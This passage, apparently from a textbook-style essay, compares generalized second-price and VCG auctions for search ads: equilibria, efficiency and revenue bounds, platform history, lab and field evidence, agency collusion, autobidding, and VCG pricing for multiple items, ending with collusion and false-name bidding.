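If the second slot draws three quarters as many clicks as the first, the solution is $\beta(v)=v-v^2/2$, which rises more and more slowly and becomes flat exactly at $v=1$. Above that ratio, the advertisers with the highest values would bid less than those just below them, so the solution is no longer an equilibrium. Lu and Riis (2016), in *Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Generalized Second Price Auctions with Allocative Externalities*, report the same limit of three quarters from Gomes and Sweeney's work. Chatterjee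 (2023), in *Bidding Dilemma In Keyword Search Auctions*, also finds a critical ratio of clicks above which GSP has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

Gomes and Sweeney also prove that an inefficient equilibrium can't be symmetric, so above the limit there is no equilibrium in which advertisers with the same value bid the same.

Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, the seller's revenue equals VCG revenue only on average. Suppose values range from zero to \$10 and the lower slot draws half as many clicks as the upper one. The hotel then bids \$3.36 and the surf school \$1.82. The airline pays \$673 an hour instead of the \$600 it would pay under VCG, and the hotel pays \$182 instead of \$200. Averaged over all the values the advertisers might have had, the seller receives \$1,000 an hour under either auction, but the payments in any particular auction will usually differ. In the clock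 auction they are equal every time, because the hotel sees when the surf school drops out before deciding when to drop out itself.

Lu and Riis argue that the missing equilibria come mostly from treating the number of clicks as fixed. In their model, users read down the page and stop when they find what they want, so a better match at the top leaves fewer clicks for the slot below. Every satisfied user brings the same profit, so advertisers who satisfy more users also value a click more. An advertiser with a high value has less reason to aim for second place, since the ad above would probably satisfy most of the users. With three advertisers, two slots and match rates uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an efficient equilibrium exists. One also exists for many other distributions, but not all.

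This objection is reasonable when a user wants to book a single flight. It is weaker when users compare several offers before choosing, or when an advertiser's value per click depends mainly on its profit margin.

### How much value GSP can lose

Equilibria with envy can put the advertisers in the wrong order. Suppose the airline leaves, and the hotel and surf school compete for the two slots with 200 and 100 clicks. The surf school bids \$2 and the hotel bids nothing. Both get their slots free, the surf school the top one and the hotel the lower one, and the hotel gains \$400. If the hotel outbid the surf school for the top slot, it would pay \$2 a click and still gain \$400. So this is a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has bid above value. The total value is \$800, but it would be \$1,000 if the hotel had the top slot.

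This is the largest possible loss with two advertisers and two slots. Caragiannis and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the greatest possible total value by the total value in the worst equilibrium, a ratio known as the *price of anarchy*. It is exactly 1.25 for two advertisers and two slots and 1.259 for three of each. They also prove the following limits for any number of advertisers and slots.

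| Situation | Ratio at most | Share of the best total value at least |
|---|---|---|
| Known values, pure Nash equilibrium | 1.282 | 78% |
| Known values, random bids or learning | 2.310 | 43% |
| Private values, Bayes–Nash equilibrium | 2.927 | 34% |

"Learning" here means that the advertisers keep changing their bids and, over time, each does at least as well as it would have with any single fixed bid. They don't have to reach an equilibrium. The last limit also holds when it is uncertain how often users will click on each ad and when advertisers' values are related. It improves on the limit of about 3.16 in Lucier and Paes Leme (2010), *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium*.

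A short proof shows why the loss can't be very large in a pure Nash equilibrium. Take an advertiser with value $v$ who should have slot $i$ but has a lower slot $j$. It gains at most $x_jv$ now. By outbidding the holder of slot $i$, whose value is $w$, it could gain at least $x_i(v-w)$, because the holder bids no more than $w$. In equilibrium it doesn't want to do this, so

$$x_jv+x_iw\;\ge\;x_iv.$$

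The inequality also holds if the advertiser already has slot $i$ or a better one. When it is summed over all advertisers, the left side is twice the actual total value and the right side is the greatest possible total value, so GSP achieves at least half the greatest possible value. The inequality also shows that two advertisers can be in the wrong order only if their values are fairly close or their slots draw fairly similar numbers of clicks, and in either case the mistake loses little value. Caragiannis and colleagues use a longer argument to lower the limit from 2 to 1.282.

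For private values, the analysis first establishes a limit of 4 by considering what would happen if an advertiser bid half its value. If the total value were less than a quarter of the maximum possible, at least one advertiser would gain by bidding this way. It could do so without knowing anything about its rivals, which helps explain why the same limit holds under learning.

These limits are for the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. The first is nearly exact, since one example has a ratio of 1.259. The limit of 2.927 guarantees only about a third of the possible value. All three assume that nobody bids above their value. Without that assumption there is no limit, for the same reason that the second-price auction has inefficient equilibria.

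### How much revenue GSP can lose

The seller's revenue is less secure. In the example without the airline, GSP earns nothing, whereas VCG would charge the hotel \$200. GSP can also earn more than VCG. Suppose two slots draw 100 and 99 clicks, and two advertisers value a click at \$100 and \$1. Honest bids are a Nash equilibrium under GSP, and the first advertiser pays \$100. Under VCG it pays \$1, because the other advertiser loses only one click by being in the lower slot.

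Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos (2012), in *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction*, conclude that no constant factor relates GSP revenue to VCG revenue in general. But they find that in any pure Nash equilibrium where no advertiser bids above their value, GSP earns at least half of the VCG revenue, not counting the VCG payment of the advertiser with the highest value. In some examples, it earns barely more than half.

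The factor of one half comes from the difference between a slot's price and its holder's bid. In an envy-free equilibrium, each advertiser compares its slot with the slot above at that slot's price, and adding up these comparisons gives every term in the VCG payment. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the comparison uses the bid of the advertiser holding the slot above, which is one rank higher than the bid that sets the slot's price. The comparisons then skip every other rank, so only every other term is sure to remain.

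In the Hawaii auction with all three advertisers, VCG collects \$200 from the hotel, so GSP is guaranteed to earn at least \$100. This guarantee is weak because VCG earns \$800 in total. It is stronger on a page with many slots, where the top advertiser pays a smaller share of the total.

With private values, GSP can again earn nothing. Lucier and colleagues give an example with three advertisers, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and three slots with click rates of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. One advertiser bids its value and the other two bid zero. Each of those two already gets a slot free, and outbidding the first advertiser would cost at least as much as the extra clicks are worth. VCG would earn 0.75 on average.

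A minimum bid largely solves this problem. With the right minimum, GSP earns in every Bayes–Nash equilibrium at least a sixth of the greatest possible revenue, which is what VCG would earn with its own best minimum bid. This holds if the advertisers' values are independent and come from the same distribution, and that distribution belongs to a broad class that includes the uniform, normal and exponential ones. But the seller has to know the distribution to choose the right minimum for GSP.

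A seller might also prefer an inefficient equilibrium. With click rates of 1, 2/3 and 1/6 and values of 1, 7/8 and 3/4, the seller earns at most 1.208 in an efficient equilibrium, but can earn 1.215 in one that puts the second advertiser in the top slot. For three slots, Lucier and colleagues calculate that the gain from inefficiency is at most about 9.4 percent. The gain disappears if the drop in clicks from each slot to the next is no larger than the drop before it, because the seller can then get the highest equilibrium revenue with the advertisers in the efficient order.

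## What advertising platforms chose and how advertisers bid

Search advertising predates GSP. From 1994, websites mostly charged for ads per thousand showings, under individually negotiated contracts that usually cost at least a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, later called Overture, began letting advertisers bid on keywords and pay only when someone clicked. It ranked the ads by bid and charged each advertiser its own bid.

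Edelman and colleagues use the airline, the hotel and the surf school to show why such bids never settled. Suppose the surf school bids its full \$2. The hotel bids \$2.01 for the lower slot and the airline \$2.02 for the top one. The hotel then does better by bidding \$2.03 for the top slot, the airline responds with \$2.04, and so on. At about \$3, the top slot is no longer worth the extra cost to the hotel, so it drops its bid back to \$2.01. The airline cuts its bid to \$2.02, and the bids start rising again.

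Advertisers bought software to keep up. If the airline's software reacts instantly and the hotel can change its bid only once a day, the hotel can never hold the top slot, so it may as well bid \$2.01. Overture would then earn about \$2 a click, no matter how much the clicks were worth to the two advertisers. Ostrovsky and Edelman estimate in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* that Overture might have earned more between June 2002 and June 2003 if it could have prevented this kind of bidding.

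Google introduced GSP in February 2002. GSP charges each advertiser one cent more than the next bid, so advertisers don't need software to keep adjusting their bids to that amount. The airline can bid \$10, leave the bid alone, and pay \$4.01 if the hotel bids \$4. Overture later switched to GSP.

### Why Google shelved VCG and came back to it

A few months after the launch, Eric Veach, GSP's main designer, worked out a truthful auction for clicks. He showed it to the economist Hal Varian, who recognized it as VCG. According to Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google when they wrote their account, the company seriously considered switching that summer. It decided not to because GSP was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

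In the GSP equilibrium with the lowest prices, the hotel bids \$3 and the seller earns \$800 an hour. If Google had switched to VCG overnight and nobody had changed their bids, the airline would have paid \$500 an hour instead of \$600, and revenue would have dropped to \$700.

Facebook did not have to retrain advertisers who were used to GSP on its own site. McLaughlin and Friedman (2016), in *Online ad auctions*, date Facebook's VCG auction to 2010 and think VCG was a natural choice because many Facebook ads don't appear in the usual vertical list. They recommend VCG for new platforms but doubt that anyone gains when an established GSP platform switches to it.

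In late 2012, Google switched to a version of VCG for its contextual ads, which match the text of the web page they appear on. By then it wanted to vary the ads' layout. One very relevant ad, enlarged and shown alone, can draw more clicks than four ads together, but the seller has to know when to enlarge it and what to charge.

Suppose the Hawaii page could show the airline's ad alone and get it 260 clicks, and that enlarging the other two ads would bring no extra clicks. Showing the airline alone creates \$2,600 of value, compared with \$2,400 for the usual pair. With honest VCG bids, the seller can see this and show the airline alone. The airline pays \$1,000, because without it the hotel would have had clicks worth \$800 and the surf school clicks worth \$200. With GSP bids, the seller may choose the wrong layout. In equilibrium the airline can bid anything above the hotel's \$3, and if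 it bids \$3.50, the seller will calculate \$910 for the airline alone and \$1,000 for the pair, and wrongly choose the pair.

Honest bids also carry over from one auction to another. Google's contextual ads sometimes compete in ad exchanges that run second-price auctions, where the hotel's GSP bid of \$3 would be too low. Even within GSP, the right bid depends on how quickly clicks fall from slot to slot. That depends on whether a page shows its ads in a column or a row, which an advertiser doesn't know in advance.

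*Broad match* creates a similar difficulty. An advertiser who chooses it makes one bid for a keyword, and the search engine also applies that bid to related searches, so a bid on "dog food" may compete when someone types "pet food". Under GSP, the hotel's lowest equilibrium bid is \$3 when the next bid is \$2 but \$2.50 when the next bid is \$1, and one bid can't equal both. Varian and Harris write that under VCG the advertiser can simply bid the average value of a click.

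Bidding the average value of a click is right when rivals' bids are unrelated to how much each search is worth to the advertiser, but rivals often want the same searches. Suppose a hotel makes a single bid for one slot on two equally common searches. A click is worth \$6 to the hotel from the first search and \$2 from the second, and a rival bids \$5 and \$1 respectively. If the hotel bids its average of \$4, it wins only the second click and gains \$1. If it bids \$5.50, it wins both and gains \$2.

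### Charging click by click

VCG payments seem to require the seller to know how many clicks each slot will draw. Varian and Harris describe a way around this. Each time someone clicks on the airline's ad, the seller charges the airline the hotel's bid of \$4. Each time someone clicks on the hotel's ad, the seller credits the airline with the difference between the hotel's bid and the surf school's, which is \$2. After an hour the airline owes

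$$200\times 4-100\times 2=600,$$

which is its VCG payment.

The airline gets a credit when someone clicks on the hotel's ad because, for that click, its presence makes the other advertisers \$2 better off. If the airline had stayed away, the surf school would have been in the lower slot and received the click, which it values at \$2. With the airline present, the click goes to the hotel, which values it at \$4.

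The system needed many adjustments for special cases. Varian and Harris called it "reasonably close" to a pure Vickrey auction and said in 2014 that it seemed to be working well, though they gave no figures.

### The rules in 2026

Google still describes a form of GSP for search ads. According to its undated help page *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser pays the least it needs to clear certain thresholds and beat the "Ad Rank" of the competitor immediately below. Besides the bid, Ad Rank takes into account the context of the search and the expected effect of additions such as a phone number. Google says an advertiser can win a higher position at a lower price than rivals who bid more. An advertiser with no eligible competitor pays a reserve price, according to Google's undated *Ad Rank thresholds* page.

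The simplest such rule ranks ads by bid times a quality score. Each advertiser then pays, per click, the next-ranked ad's bid times that ad's score, divided by its own score. If the airline's score is twice the hotel's and the hotel bids \$4, the airline pays \$2 a click.

Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, write in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* that Google Search and Microsoft Bing use GSP and that Facebook uses VCG for its ads. The split of a decade earlier therefore seems to have lasted.

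### Laboratory comparisons

A platform could compare the two rules by alternating between them, but McLaughlin and Friedman point out that unannounced switches would probably provoke a lawsuit and announced ones would annoy advertisers. Most direct comparisons therefore come from laboratory experiments.

In *Theoretical and experimental investigations of the performance of keyword auction mechanisms* (2010), Fukuda, Kamijo and colleagues ran the first experiment, with 90 students in groups of five. Each group bid for five slots in 100 rounds of either GSP or VCG. The students knew only their own values, and nobody told the VCG groups that honest bidding was best. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible order of advertisers and 1 is the best, efficiency in the last 50 rounds averaged 0.91 under VCG and 0.88 under GSP. Neither this difference nor the difference in average revenue was significant,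 but revenue varied less from round to round under VCG. The bids formed a Nash equilibrium in 56 of the last 450 VCG auctions and 10 of the last 450 GSP auctions.

McLaughlin and Friedman, with funding from Google, found a larger gap. Each session had 20 three-minute periods, in which four people competed for three slots and could change their bids at any time. The table gives average efficiency on a scale where 0 is the average result of placing the bidders at random and 100 is the best possible result.

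| Bidders' values and instructions | GSP | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart, full instructions | 86.2 | 88.9 |
| Close together, full instructions | 55.5 | 76.5 |
| Close together, identical short instructions | 65.5 | 81.1 |

The short instructions explained only that a bidder's rank determined their slot and that other people's bids determined its price, so VCG's advantage doesn't come just from a better explanation of its rules.

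A likelier reason is that equilibrium bids under GSP are very close together, so a small mistake can put bidders in the wrong order. In one version, the slots drew 400, 380 and 190 clicks, and the bidders valued a click at 47, 45, 40 and 37. The second and third bidders should bid 45 and 40 under VCG, but about 38.8 and 38.5 in the GSP equilibrium with the lowest prices.

The scale makes the effect of such mistakes look larger than it is. In that version, the bidders' values are so similar that a random allocation achieves 94 percent of the greatest possible value. A score of 55 corresponds to about 97 percent, and VCG's advantage of about 20 points amounts to a little over 1 percent of the total value.

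Revenue was about the same under both rules. VCG was more efficient and so created more total value, but the bidder with the lowest value, who expected to win nothing, often bid far too little. That low bid lowers what every higher bidder pays under VCG, but only one bidder's price under GSP.

Other experiments suggest better revenue prospects for GSP. Che, Choi and Kim (2017, *An experimental study of sponsored-search auctions*) and Bae and Kagel (2019, *An experimental study of the generalized second price auction*) both found that people bid more than they would in the GSP equilibrium that matches VCG. McLaughlin and Friedman saw these higher bids mostly in the first four periods, so inexperience may explain some of them.

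### Estimates from search auctions

In real auctions, a search engine applies an advertiser's standing bid to many searches, while the quality scores and the set of competitors change from search to search. Most of these experiments leave out this variation. Athey and Nekipelov (2011) included it in their model in *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions* and applied the model to historical data for two search phrases.

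With so much variation, raising a bid slightly doesn't move an advertiser up a whole slot. It brings a few more clicks on average, at a higher average price. If a bid of $b$ brings $Q(b)$ clicks at a total cost of $C(b)$, an advertiser who values a click at $v$ gains $vQ(b)-C(b)$, and the best bid satisfies

$$v=\frac{C'(b)}{Q'(b)}.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of one more click, which a researcher can estimate from past auctions. If a higher bid would bring ten more clicks for another \$30, a click must be worth about \$3 to an advertiser who is bidding well. Athey and Nekipelov found that clicks were worth two to three times their price.

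Advertisers bid less than their clicks are worth to them because, as with the company that wanted two vans, winning more raises the price of what they would already get. Some lower their bids more than others, so their ads don't always appear in the right order. A separate Vickrey auction for each search would avoid this, because honest bidding would be best whatever the scores. Athey and Nekipelov estimate that it would be 2.3 percent more efficient than GSP for one search phrase and 0.6 percent more efficient for the other. It would earn 3.4 percent more revenue than GSP for the first phrase, but GSP would earn 12 percent more for the second.

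The sample covers only two phrases, the value estimates assume that advertisers bid optimally, and nobody observed the Vickrey auctions. Still, the efficiency estimates are close to what the laboratory results imply when converted into shares of total value. The choice of rule seems to change efficiency by a percent or two and revenue by more, though the direction of the revenue change is unpredictable.

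### Agencies that bid for several advertisers

Many advertisers hire a marketing agency to bid for them, and sometimes one agency represents several advertisers in the same auction. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, study what happens if the agency coordinates their bids. In their model, GSP does at least as badly as VCG, and often worse, even though VCG has a reputation for being vulnerable to collusion.

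In their main example, four slots draw 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. One agency represents the first and third advertisers. The next table shows what the seller earns and every bid except the highest, which doesn't affect revenue.

| Auction | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, no agency | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96 |
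| VCG, agency | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 86 |
| GSP, no agency | 3.15 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 1 | 96 |
| GSP, agency that must look competitive | 2.90 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1 | 86 |
| GSP, agency with a free hand | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1 | 82 |

Under VCG, the agency lowers its third-place client's bid to just above the fourth bid, so the client keeps its slot. The agency can't lower the bid further, because a client who lost its slot would do better to leave the agency and bid alone. The lower bid saves 5 for the agency's other client, in the top slot, and 5 for the independent advertiser in second place, who still bids honestly.

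Under GSP, the third bid directly sets only the second advertiser's price. When that price falls, the second advertiser has less reason to want the top slot and lowers its own bid, which reduces the price of the top slot too. In the fourth row, each of these two effects reduces the seller's revenue by 5. An agency that doesn't mind whether its bids look competitive can reduce revenue further, because it can lower the third bid to just above the fourth advertiser's, which is only 1.60 under GSP.

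GSP can also become inefficient. In another example, the agency lowers one client's bid so far that the independent advertiser with the fourth-highest value prefers the cheap slot just above that client. The agency's other client, who would have that slot in the efficient order, moves up to the fourth slot. In the same model, the agency never changes the efficient order under VCG.

Competition between agencies doesn't reliably help. An agency's bid for one client can set the price another of its clients pays, so the auction works partly like Overture's old one. With several such agencies, there may be no stable set of bids. These results assume that everyone knows everyone's values and that independent advertisers choose the low bids that lead to VCG prices. If they bid higher, there is more GSP revenue to lose.

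### When the seller misjudges the slots

Advertisers want customers, but search engines mostly observe clicks. If clicks from one slot lead to more sales than clicks from another, the search engine will misjudge how much better one slot is, and counting clicks doesn't correct the error. VCG is then no longer truthful. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes prove in *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification* that GSP still has an efficient Nash equilibrium whenever VCG does, and also in some cases where VCG doesn't.

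VCG sets prices using the differences in clicks between slots, so a small error in estimating one slot's clicks can matter. Suppose three advertisers value a useful click at \$10, \$9 and \$8, and three slots bring 200, 190 and 180 useful clicks, but the seller thinks the middle slot brings 188. That estimate is off by only about 1 percent, but the seller calculates the differences as 12 and 8 instead of 10 and 10, an error of 20 percent in each.

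The second advertiser's bid now has to satisfy two conditions. The third advertiser would gain \$80 of value by moving up to the middle slot and would pay 8 times the second advertiser's bid, so the second advertiser must bid at least \$10 to keep it out. The first advertiser would lose \$100 by moving down to the middle slot and would save 12 times the second advertiser's bid, so the second advertiser can bid at most \$8.33 to keep it on top, and no bid meets both conditions. Under GSP, which charges for the whole slot, bids of \$10, \$0.50 and \$0.40 are an efficient equilibrium.

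The theorem doesn't measure how much value is lost, however, and in this example the loss is small. If everyone bids honestly under VCG, the first advertiser gains \$1,828, but it could gain \$1,836 by dropping to the middle slot. Total value would then fall by \$10 out of \$5,150. An advertiser might not notice the extra \$8 or bother to pursue it. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that VCG keeps its advantages under every error in the seller's data, but a weaker reason to prefer GSP.

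When advertisers don't know each other's values, GSP may have no equilibrium even if the seller judges the slots correctly. Dütting and colleagues therefore compare VCG with a rule like Overture's, under which advertisers pay what they bid. If all values come from the same distribution, that rule has an efficient equilibrium whenever VCG does, and in some cases when VCG doesn't.

### When software bids to a target

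The analysis so far assumes that every advertiser maximizes value minus payment. Many advertisers now give the platform's software a budget or a target, such as an average cost per sale, and let it choose their bids. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) distinguishes software that maximizes value minus payment from software that maximizes sales without exceeding a target average cost.

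The second kind has a reason to overbid even in a second-price auction. Suppose its only constraint is that the airline's total payments may not exceed the total value of its clicks. One click is worth \$10 to the airline, and no one else bids on it. Another is worth \$1 to the airline and \$9 to the hotel, which bids its value. An airline that cared about value minus payment would let the hotel have the second click. The software can bid ten times the airline's value for each click, win both, and pay \$9 for clicks worth \$11. This satisfies the constraint, but the total value is \$11 instead of the \$19 it would be if the hotel won the second click. Each auction has one slot, so GSP and VCG give the same result.

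There is a limit to the damage if nobody bids below value. When a click goes to the wrong advertiser, the winner pays at least the bid of the right one, which is at least what the click is worth to the right one. So for every click, the winner's value plus the winner's payment is at least the greatest possible value. Adding up all the clicks, and remembering that total payments don't exceed total value, gives

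$$2\times\text{total value}\;\ge\;\text{greatest possible total value}.$$

In *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, Dütting and colleagues prove the same limit of one half for GSP and VCG on shopping pages, where a retailer can win several slots for different products. In this version of GSP, a retailer's own products don't set each other's prices. In their example, three slots have click rates of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. One retailer bids 15 and 6 for two products, and the other bids 10 and 8. The first retailer wins the top slot and the second wins the other two. They pay 10 and 7.2 under GSP, but would pay 4.6 and 4.2 under VCG with the same bids.

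They also prove that both auctions always have an equilibrium in which each retailer's software multiplies all its values by a single number, as the airline's did. This uniform bidding is the best strategy in a truthful auction but not always in GSP, and without it GSP no longer guarantees any share of the possible value. So although the two auctions have equal limits, GSP's guarantee is less dependable, because a retailer may gain by having its software bid differently.

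Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be hard to find. Hansen, Li and Nie (2026) show in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* that finding even an approximate equilibrium under GSP is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which no fast method is known. This holds for both budgets and return targets, even when every product gets a slot and all slots draw the same number of clicks, so that bids affect only payments. With identical slots, the equilibrium price is easy to find if each advertiser has one ad, but the problem becomes hard when an advertiser must use one multiplier for a whole catalogue. The result concerns worst cases, and the bidding software may do well in ordinary ones.

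Better predictions don't necessarily help the platform either. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, and each of two advertisers values a different kind at \$10 and the other at nothing. If the platform can't tell the users apart, both advertisers bid \$5 in a second-price auction and the winner pays \$5. If it can tell them apart, each advertiser wins the users it values and pays nothing. The average value per user rises from \$5 to \$10, but revenue falls to zero. Badanidiyuru shows that, without budget limits, finer predictions never reduce total value under VCG when bidding software maximizes value minus payment, but can reduce it when the software bids to a target cost. For target-cost software, pay-your-bid pricing is the only rule he studies under which finer predictions never reduce revenue, and this holds only if advertisers have no budget limits.

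## Different items and packages

A search company can work out what every slot is worth to an advertiser from a single bid per click. For most goods that differ, a seller needs more than one number from each buyer. Suppose a seller has two houses, X and Y, and three buyers who each want at most one.

| Buyer | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

The efficient assignment gives X to buyer 1 and Y to buyer 2, for a total value of 17. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would still get Y and buyer 3 would get X, for a total of 12. With buyer 1 present, buyers 2 and 3 get a total value of 7, so buyer 1 pays $12-7=5$. Without buyer 2, buyer 1 would still get X and buyer 3 would get Y, for a total of 13. With buyer 2 present, buyers 1 and 3 get a total value of 10, so buyer 2 pays $13-10=3$.

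At prices of 5 for X and 3 for Y, nobody wants to switch. Buyer 1 gains 5 from X and would gain 3 from Y. Buyer 2 gains 4 from Y and would gain 3 from X. Buyer 3 would gain nothing from either house. The seller could post the two prices and let the buyers choose. Buyer 1 would take X and buyer 2 would take Y, as long as buyer 3, who is indifferent, bought neither.

### The lowest prices that clear the market

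Any market-clearing prices must be at least 5 for X and 3 for Y, because otherwise buyer 3 would want a house too. VCG charges exactly these amounts. *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) proved that the VCG payments are the lowest market-clearing prices whenever each buyer wants at most one item. This means that one set of market-clearing prices is the lowest for every item at once, so the lowest price for X never requires a higher price for Y.

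The clearing prices can also be much higher. Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, show that the highest clearing price of an item is the total value that would be lost without it. Without X, the best total would fall from 17 to 7, so X can cost up to 10. Similarly, Y can cost up to 7. But not every combination of prices within these ranges clears the market. If X cost 10 and Y cost 3, buyer 1 would switch to Y.

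Roughgarden proves Leonard's theorem in two steps. For the first, take any clearing prices $q$, let $Q$ be their sum, and suppose that buyer $i$ gets item $j$. At these prices, every other buyer likes what they have at least as much as what they would get in the best assignment without $i$. The others now pay $Q-q_j$ in total, and in that other assignment they would pay at most $Q$. Adding up their gains gives

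$$\text{others' total with } i-(Q-q_j)\;\ge\;\text{others' best total without } i-Q.$$

Rearranging shows that $q_j$ is at least the others' best total without $i$ minus their total with $i$. This difference is the VCG payment, so no clearing price can be lower.

It remains to show that the VCG payments $p$ clear the market themselves. The prints illustrated the fact needed here, that a VCG price equals the value a duplicate of the item would add. Suppose a duplicate of some other item $\ell$ appears. One way to use it is to give it to buyer $i$ in place of $j$ and reassign the original items among the others. Buyer $i$'s value changes by $v_{i\ell}-v_{ij}$. The others gain $p_j$, because they can now do as well as if $i$ had never come. The best use of the duplicate adds $p_\ell$, so this use cannot add more:

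$$p_\ell\;\ge\;v_{i\ell}-v_{ij}+p_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{ij}-p_j\;\ge\;v_{i\ell}-p_\ell.$$

Buyer $i$ therefore likes $j$ at its price at least as much as $\ell$ at its price. The same argument works for a buyer who gets nothing if we replace $v_{ij}$ and $p_j$ with zero.

The theorem covers all the earlier sales in which each buyer wanted one item. In the sale of identical prints, each buyer values every print equally, and in the sale of advertising slots, an advertiser values each slot at its number of clicks times the advertiser's value per click.

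A buyer can also displace someone who doesn't want the same item. Suppose buyer 3 has no use for Y. Buyer 2 still has to pay 1 for Y, because without buyer 2 the best plan would be to move buyer 1 from X to Y, which loses 4, and give X to buyer 3, which gains 5. If X costs 5, Y also has to cost at least 1, or buyer 1 would prefer Y to X.

*Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986) describes two auctions with rising prices, one that reaches the lowest clearing prices exactly and another that comes as close as the seller likes. In the exact version, the auctioneer finds a smallest set of items that too many buyers want and raises the prices in that set together. With the original values, all three buyers want X when both prices are zero, so only the price of X rises. When X costs 2, buyer 2 prefers Y and buyer 3 is indifferent between the houses. Three buyers now want two houses,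 so both prices rise together until buyer 3 drops out, when X costs 5 and Y costs 3.

A seller who wants more than the lowest clearing prices would generally have to give up another desirable property, such as truthfulness or fairness. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) cites other economists' results that when each buyer wants one item, the lowest clearing prices earn the most revenue of any truthful rule that never makes a buyer worse off, never pays buyers, and meets weak conditions of efficiency and fairness. This holds even without quasilinear utility.

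### Buyers who want several items

VCG payments may not match clearing prices when a buyer wants more than one item. In an example from Gul and Stacchetti, two buyers compete for three identical objects, and each values one object at 10, two at 18 and three at 20. One buyer gets two objects and the other gets one. The only clearing price is 8, so they would pay 16 and 8 at that price. Under VCG they pay 10 and 2. The buyer with one object pays 2 because a third object would add 2 to the other buyer's value.

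Gul and Stacchetti prove that VCG never charges a buyer more than the buyer's items would cost at the lowest clearing prices, if such prices exist. They also show that the two amounts are equal in large enough markets if the items are substitutes, a condition explained below. With $m$ objects, $m+1$ copies of every object and every buyer are enough. In their example, two copies are enough, because a buyer then displaces only units that the others value at 8.

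*A flow-based ascending auction to compute buyer-optimal Walrasian prices* (2023) shows that treating a buyer who wants two items as two buyers who want one each doesn't restore the match with VCG prices. Vickrey warned about this mistake when he wrote of built-in collusion.

Package bids cause a deeper problem. Suppose two identical apples are for sale. A bids 5 for one apple, B bids 2 for one, and C bids 6 for both but has no use for a single apple. A and B win, since their total of 7 is more than 6. A pays $6-2=4$, because the others would get a value of 6 without A but get only B's 2 with A. By the same rule, B pays $6-5=1$.

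Identical apples therefore sell for 4 and 1, and the seller receives 5 although C offered 6. No single price per apple supports this outcome, because B buys only if the price is at most 2, while C, who would pay 6 for two apples, stays out only if it is at least 3. No other outcome has a clearing price per apple either. Gul and Stacchetti prove that for any buyer whose items are not substitutes, there are other buyers, each wanting one item, such that no clearing prices exist. Here C is the first buyer, and A and B are the others.

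Prices can be unequal even without a buyer like C. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for two, and another offers 12 for one and 20 for two. Each wins one item, and they pay 8 and 1, respectively. The difference may look unfair, but each pays the amount that a second item would have added to the other's value.

### Low revenue, loser collusion and false names

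The apple seller loses 1 compared with C's offer. Ausubel and Milgrom show that the loss can be total. A government sells two spectrum licenses to three companies, National, Metro and Coast. National wants both licenses or neither and values the pair at \$2 billion. Metro and Coast each want one license and value it at \$2 billion.

Metro and Coast win. Without Metro, the other two companies could have had \$2 billion of value in total, which is the same as Coast gets when Metro takes part. Metro therefore pays nothing, and Coast pays nothing for the same reason. If the government had sold the licenses only as a pair, all three companies would have been willing to pay \$2 billion.

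Revenue would have been higher with fewer bidders. If Coast doesn't bid, Metro and National tie at \$2 billion, and the winner pays \$2 billion. If Coast bids $b$ billion, up to 2, Metro's price drops to $2-b$ billion and Coast pays nothing, so the government loses a dollar of revenue for every dollar Coast bids.

The reason is that Metro and Coast need each other to beat National. When both win, each pays National's bid minus the other's bid, or zero if the difference is negative. A higher bid doesn't change the bidder's own price, but it lowers the partner's price.

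Two losers can exploit this. Suppose Metro and Coast value a license at \$0.5 billion each. With honest bids, National wins and pays \$1 billion. If Metro and Coast both bid \$2 billion, they win the licenses for nothing. The government's revenue falls by \$1 billion, and the total value falls from \$2 billion to \$1 billion. In the second-price auction, losers can't gain by raising their bids together, because one of them would have to pay at least the original winner's bid.

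The scheme requires Metro and Coast to trust each other. If Coast bids its true \$0.5 billion, Metro has to pay \$1.5 billion for a license worth \$0.5 billion, while Coast still gets its license free. But Coast gains nothing by breaking the deal, so the need for trust gives only limited protection against the scheme. Another bidder who wants a single license gives better protection. If that bidder bids \$1 billion, Metro and Coast would each have to pay at least that much.

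A single bidder can do this without a partner. Suppose one company values one license at \$0.5 billion and the pair at \$1 billion. If it bids its true values, it loses to National. If it instead registers under two names and bids \$2 billion for one license under each, it wins both and pays nothing.

A bidder who would win anyway can also use false names to pay less. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf 2007) gives an example from earlier work on false names, in which one bidder values a package of three items at \$2 and another values it at \$3. The second bidder should win and pay \$2, but can get the items for free by entering under three names and bidding \$1 for one item under each. A government that licenses telecom companies can probably check bidders' identities, but an online auction site may not be able to. Rothkopf notes that the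 seller would also need to know about contracts between the bidders.

### Why the seller can get less than a loser offered

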